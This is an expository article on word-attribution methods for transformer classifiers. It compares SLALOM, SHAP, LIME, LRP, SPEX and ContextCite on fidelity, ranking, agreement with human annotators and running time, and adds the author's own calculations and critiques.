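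The GAM's high error is odd because the linear model is a special case of the GAM, so the best GAM fits the same data at least as well as the best linear model. The likely cause is the fitting procedure. The GAM has 300 weights, one for each of the ten words at each of 30 positions, and the researchers fitted it with a LASSO penalty of 0.01 because the fit was numerically unstable without one. LASSO penalizes the absolute size of the weights, which pulls them all toward zero.

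A rough calculation, again not in the paper, suggests that the penalty is large enough to explain the gap. In its usual form, LASSO shrinks a weight by about the penalty divided by the variance of the input. "Perfect" appears in any given early position in about 5% of texts, so the variance is about 0.048 and the shrinkage about 0.2. With around five non-neutral words per text, this adds about 0.2 to the mean squared error, or 20 on the table's scale. The actual gap for two-layer BERT is 19.9. The same penalty would barely affect the linear model, because its inputs are word counts, which vary much more. It is therefore more useful to compare SLALOM with the linear model.

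Even there, the data make it hard to tell a sum from an average, because most texts had close to 15 words, and at a fixed length a sum is a multiple of an average. A SLALOM with values 15 times the additive weights can approximate the true additive rule on such texts with an error of roughly 20 on the same scale. SLALOM's error for GPT-2 is about that size, so it's weak evidence that GPT-2 computes an average. Its error for BERT is better evidence, at 9.9 against 28.4 for the linear model. The linear model's errors are also modest in absolute terms. If the transformers' outputs varied about as much as the true log odds, the linear model left only about 5% of the variance unexplained for two-layer BERT.

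In the second test, Leemann and colleagues checked whether a SLALOM's scores could be recovered from transformers trained on its data. They generated data from a SLALOM with known scores, trained transformers on the data and fitted a new SLALOM to each transformer. They then compared the new scores with the originals, averaging over five runs. On 200 test texts, the mean squared error between the outputs of the original and recovered SLALOMs was never above 0.00017. The mean squared errors in the scores were larger. For two-layer models, they were 0.0009 for DistilBERT, 0.0037 for BERT and 0.0165 for GPT-2. The GPT-2 figure was the highest of all and corresponds to a typical error of about 0.13 per score.

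Unsurprisingly, the outputs match better than the scores. A small change in a token's importance changes the output in proportion to αᵢ(vᵢ − F). If the token's value vᵢ is close to the text's output F, its importance hardly affects the output and is therefore hard to estimate.

In this test, SLALOM recovered the data's scores from the trained transformers, whereas SHAP had not recovered the weights in the additive experiment. However, the transformers in this test were trained on 20 × 20,000 texts, sixteen times as many as in the additive experiment. With equal training, the contrast between the two kinds of data might be smaller.

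## How additive and SLALOM explanations perform on language models

Even if no additive model matches a transformer on all texts, one can still approximate it closely near a particular text, just as a short stretch of a curve can be almost straight. An explanation of one review only has to describe the transformer's behaviour around that review. The theorem doesn't establish how well an additive surrogate describes that behaviour, so researchers have to measure its fidelity.

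Leemann and colleagues used film reviews from IMDB and restaurant reviews from Yelp. They trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 classifiers on 5,000 reviews from each site, with two-layer versions for IMDB and six-layer versions for Yelp. The models had 31 to 124 million parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards. Five of the six classifiers labelled 86% to 90% of 100 test reviews correctly, but GPT-2 reached only 74% on IMDB.

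### Predicting the effect of deletions

In the fidelity test, the researchers deleted up to ten random tokens from a review and used each explanation to predict the change in the model's output. SLALOM-fidel had about 70% less squared error than the next-best method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LIME and Kernel SHAP did about as well as LRP, and the researchers suggest this may be the best any linear surrogate can do.

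LRP works backwards through the network from the output score. At each layer it divides a unit's share of the score among the inputs that produced it, until every token has a share. This takes a single backward pass but requires access to the model's internals. The version tested here, AttnLRP, has special rules for attention. LRP doesn't fit a surrogate, so Leemann and colleagues treated its scores as the weights of a linear model.

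Much of SLALOM-fidel's lead may come from being fitted on copies of the review with up to five deletions, which are very similar to the test cases. The paper describes this sampling as similar to LIME's but doesn't give the deletion sizes for LIME itself. LIME's original procedure deletes a random number of words, which can be a large part of the text. Kernel SHAP gives the most weight to copies that lack very few words or nearly all of them.

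The formula for deleting one token from a SLALOM extends to several, and it suggests that the second score contributes little here. If the deleted tokens have a total weight of A, the output changes by

−Σ αᵢ(vᵢ − F) / (1 − A),

where the sum runs over the deleted tokens. Without the denominator, this is an additive explanation with the single score αᵢ(vᵢ − F) for each token. The reviews have about 200 tokens on average, and ten random tokens out of 200 carry 5% of the total weight on average. The two predictions therefore usually differ by only about 5%, although the gap is larger when a deletion hits a token with an unusually high weight. A linear regression on SLALOM-fidel's own samples should do almost as well as SLALOM-fidel, and this is the comparison the experiment needs. Without it, the 70% figure shows that SLALOM-fidel predicts small deletions well, but not that doing so takes two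 scores per token.

The formula also shows why SHAP is at a disadvantage in this test. In a model that averages, the scores αᵢ(vᵢ − F) sum to zero over the whole text, and deleting typical tokens leaves the output unchanged. But SHAP scores must sum to the difference between the outputs for the full text and the empty text. If that difference is 4 and the text has 200 tokens, the SHAP scores average 0.02 per token, so SHAP predicts that deleting ten typical tokens will lower the output by 0.2.

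### Ranking tests

Many people use an explanation only to find the most important words, and deletion and insertion tests check how well it ranks them. A deletion test removes the highest-scoring tokens first and averages the fall in the predicted class's score. An insertion test adds tokens in the same order and averages how far the score remains below that of the full review. The table gives the averages over the three models, using linearized scores for SLALOM.

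| Method | IMDB insertion (lower is better) | IMDB deletion (higher is better) | Yelp insertion (lower is better) | Yelp deletion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLALOM-fidel | 0.032 | 0.866 | 0.021 | 0.687 |
| SLALOM-eff | 0.049 | 0.852 | 0.029 | 0.801 |
| SHAP | 0.032 | 0.868 | 0.018 | 0.854 |
| LRP | 0.041 | 0.850 | 0.022 | 0.788 |
| LIME | 0.094 | 0.731 | 0.053 | 0.663 |

SLALOM-fidel matches SHAP on IMDB, but both versions of SLALOM do worse than SHAP on the Yelp deletion test. LIME's poor averages on IMDB are mostly due to GPT-2, for which its deletion score was 0.479. For BERT it scored 0.875, close to SHAP's 0.881.

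SLALOM-fidel's weak result on Yelp deletion is probably another effect of sampling, because the test removes far more than five tokens. This is the trade-off in Han and colleagues' "no free lunch" theorem, where making an explanation more accurate in one neighbourhood can make it less accurate in another. The linearized formula, which leaves out the text's overall output, may also have worsened the ranking.

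SLALOM's good rankings are hard to credit to its resemblance to attention, because it also ranked words well for a model without attention. Leemann and colleagues applied SLALOM-eff to a small feed-forward network that received only weighted word counts. SLALOM-eff's deletion score was 0.960, ahead of LIME's 0.948 and SHAP's 0.802, so an explanation can evidently rank words well without having the same form as the model.

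### Human judgments and running time

Human annotators had marked the words in the Yelp reviews that they considered important for the rating. Leemann and colleagues measured agreement with these marks as the probability that a marked word gets a higher score than an unmarked one, so 0.5 is chance. The table gives the average agreement over the three Yelp models and the time needed to explain one prediction. The surrogate methods used 5,000 samples each.

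| Method | Agreement with marked words | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| SLALOM-eff (importance) | 0.72 | 2.0 |
| LIME | 0.71 | 3.9 |
| SHAP | 0.71 | 11.6 |

The differences in agreement are small. More fundamentally, a faithful explanation would score badly on this measure if the classifier relied on words that no person would mark.

Importance scores did best at predicting the marked words, and the researchers conclude from this that importance and value scores serve different purposes. But the gap was small, with importance scores averaging 0.724 and value scores 0.716, and value scores did slightly better for DistilBERT. The two scores differ more clearly when compared with the weights of a naive Bayes classifier, which weights each word by how much more often it occurs in positive reviews than in negative ones. The rank correlation with these weights was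 0.64 for value scores and 0.34 for importance scores. Combining the two scores raised it only to 0.65.

SLALOM-eff is fast because it runs the model on two-token texts, which saves more time on large models. For BLOOM, a transformer with 7.1 billion parameters, an explanation from 1,000 samples took 0.6 seconds with SLALOM-eff, 15.7 with LIME and 25.0 with SHAP. SLALOM-eff also needs fewer samples than the 5,000 used in the main tests. With 500 samples, it scored 0.924 on a deletion test, compared with 0.914 for SHAP with its default settings.

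LRP is still about a hundred times faster than SLALOM-eff on the small classifiers and does about as well on most of these tests. SLALOM's practical advantage is that it needs only the model's output probabilities, so it works on models available only through a company's interface and doesn't need new propagation rules for each architecture.

### Larger models and a case study

On BLOOM, SLALOM's agreement with the marked words was 0.74, about the same as on the small classifiers. On Mamba, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters that doesn't use standard attention, SLALOM's value scores reached 0.62, but its importance scores reached only 0.44, which is worse than chance.

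They also tried SLALOM on two OpenAI models, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o mini. They asked each model to label a film review 0 or 1, computed a score from the probabilities of the two answers and fitted SLALOM-eff to 500 samples. The result was two reviews with highlighted words. This shows that the method runs on such models, but without a fidelity measurement there is little evidence of whether the highlights are right. Both models are also several generations old.

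In a case study of how the two scores can be used, the researchers computed SLALOM scores for about 1,200 tokens from 15 film reviews. They kept the tokens with an importance above 2, reasoning that the others would have little effect in a longer text. The tokens with strongly negative values included "anyway", "somehow", "probably", "maybe", "however" and "surprised", none of which is plainly negative. The researchers added some of these words to a positive review in four small edits, which made BERT classify it as negative even though its content was essentially unchanged.

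The edits confirm that the scores revealed a real weakness, which is stronger evidence than a plausible-looking map. But this is only one hand-built example, and the study didn't test whether LIME or SHAP would have led to the same words. Importance scores are clearly useful here because they help separate words that keep their influence in a full review from words like "the", which had a positive value in another review but almost no weight.

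### Interactions between words

More recent work compares additive explanations with ones that include interactions, which are effects that depend on several words together. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) give the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that give each word a single score mark both "never" and "fails" as positive, while SPEX attributes the positive effect to the pair.

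SPEX uses a form of Fourier transform to express the model's output as a sum of terms for single words and groups of words. There are too many possible groups to try them all, but usually only a few matter. To find them, SPEX masks words in patterns based on an error-correcting code, then works out the important groups from the model's outputs, much as a receiver reconstructs a message from a noisy signal.

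Kang and colleagues tested it on a DistilBERT sentiment classifier. They masked random subsets of the words, about half the words on average, and measured how much of the variance in the output each explanation accounted for (R²). A perfect explanation scores 1, and a score below 0 means the explanation does worse than always predicting the average output.

| Words in review | SHAP | LIME | Single words and pairs | SPEX |
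|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 32–63 | −0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 128–255 | −3.94 | 0.63 | – | 0.82 |
| 1,024–2,047 | −17.31 | 0.59 | – | 0.71 |

The column for single words and pairs comes from Faith-Banzhaf, an older method that takes too much computation for long texts. These results apply directly to masked texts of fixed length, where the impossibility theorem does not rule out an exactly additive classifier, but the classifier was not exactly additive on them. In short reviews, adding pairs accounted for most of what the single-word explanation missed. The missing part was therefore largely ordinary interaction between words, which an additive explanation would miss in any kind of model.

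LIME and SHAP are both additive, but their results differ greatly. SHAP's scores must add up to a fixed total, which makes them a poor fit for texts with half the words masked. How a method chooses its scores can therefore matter more than whether it allows interactions, and this may also explain some of SLALOM's 70% lead.

SPEX needed 16,000 to 43,000 model runs per explanation in these tests. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut this to about a tenth in *ProxySPEX*. They observed that when a group of words matters, its smaller subgroups usually matter too. Decision trees are good at learning such patterns, so ProxySPEX trains a set of trees to imitate the language model and extracts the interactions from them. Its explanations were about 15% to 25% more faithful than those of a linear surrogate. ProxySPEX also kept improving with more model runs, while the linear surrogate stopped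 improving. Neither study included SLALOM in its comparisons.

### Why linear surrogates sometimes work well

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, view additive explanations more favourably. Their method, ContextCite, identifies which sentences in a language model's prompt led it to make a particular statement. It deletes random sets of sentences, measures how likely the model still is to produce the statement, and fits a linear surrogate that gives most sentences a score of zero. They found such surrogates "often quite faithful". In one example, 32 altered prompts were enough to fit the surrogate for a context of 98 sentences. Two sentences were mainly responsible for the statement, and the effect of deleting both was nearly the sum of the effects of deleting each alone.

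The size of the units is one likely reason for the difference. Words in a sentence modify one another, whereas a sentence often makes sense by itself, and a statement in a summary may depend on only one or two sentences in the source text. But larger units aren't always enough. Kang and colleagues also used sentences as units on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, and LIME's R² was only 0.38 to 0.53, compared with 0.57 to 0.87 for SPEX.

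A simple model of such questions gives similar numbers. Suppose the output is high only when all the necessary sentences are present, and each is present half the time. The best additive surrogate then explains 67% of the variance if two sentences are necessary, and 43% if three are. It still ranks the prompts with all the necessary sentences first. This affects the comparison because one of ContextCite's two main measures is a rank correlation, which is less strict than R².

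Whether sentences appear to interact also depends on the scale used to measure the output. ContextCite predicts log odds, while Kang and colleagues used the average log-probability of the words in the answer. Suppose an answer has a probability of 10%, and each of two sentences multiplies its odds by 20. Each sentence raises the log odds by 3.0, so the effects are additive. The first sentence raises the log-probability by 1.93 but the second raises it by only 0.35, an interaction that arises because log-probability cannot go above zero.

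The kind of removal also differs. ContextCite deletes sentences, so its prompts vary in length, as the texts in the theorem do. But the proof also depends on texts that contain only copies of one token, and ContextCite's prompts always include the user's question. None of these studies varied unit size, output scale and kind of removal separately on the same model, so their relative importance is uncertain.

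### Reading a word-importance map

A map with one score per word can show which words to check first, and with a suitable method, the scores can also predict the effect of removing a few words. The most reliable way to measure a single word's effect is to delete it and run the model again. Doing this for every word in a 200-word review takes 200 runs, far fewer than the 5,000 samples in the SLALOM tests.

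Such a map misleads readers in cases like "Her acting never fails to impress." The positive score for "never" correctly predicts the effect of masking the word, which turns the classifier's output negative. But the score doesn't mean that the classifier treats "never" as a positive word, or that the word would raise the score of another review. A score near zero is ambiguous, because a word can have two opposite effects that cancel. If the model averages, the same word gets smaller scores in longer texts, so scores from different texts aren't comparable.

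SLALOM's second score helps with some of this, but not with a pair such as "never fails", whose effect is the opposite of what its parts suggest. One can test a suspected pair by running the model on the full text, with each word removed in turn, and with both removed. If the effect of removing both is far from the sum of the two separate effects, one score per word cannot describe all four outputs.

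Methods that report interactions automatically are harder to read, as Butler and colleagues acknowledge about ProxySPEX. Baniecki and colleagues try to make interactions easier to follow by giving them a direction, measuring how much one token changes another token's LRP score. For a recipe request to Google's Gemma 3 model, LRP ranked "recipe", "vegan" and "butter" highest, and their method added a link between "honey" and "butter". They describe their language-model results as a qualitative showcase and say a rigorous comparison would need fidelity tests.

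A faithful explanation may still be of little use to its reader. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, propose five levels of evidence: suitability for the task, expert review, a stable meaning across users, success on many datasets, and predictions that new experiments confirm. They rate SPEX, which Yu helped to develop, as partly meeting three levels and not addressing stable meaning or experimental confirmation. SLALOM's published tests mostly concern the first level, and Leemann and colleagues leave user studies to future work. It is therefore still unknown whether people predict a model's behaviour better when they see two scores per word instead of one.
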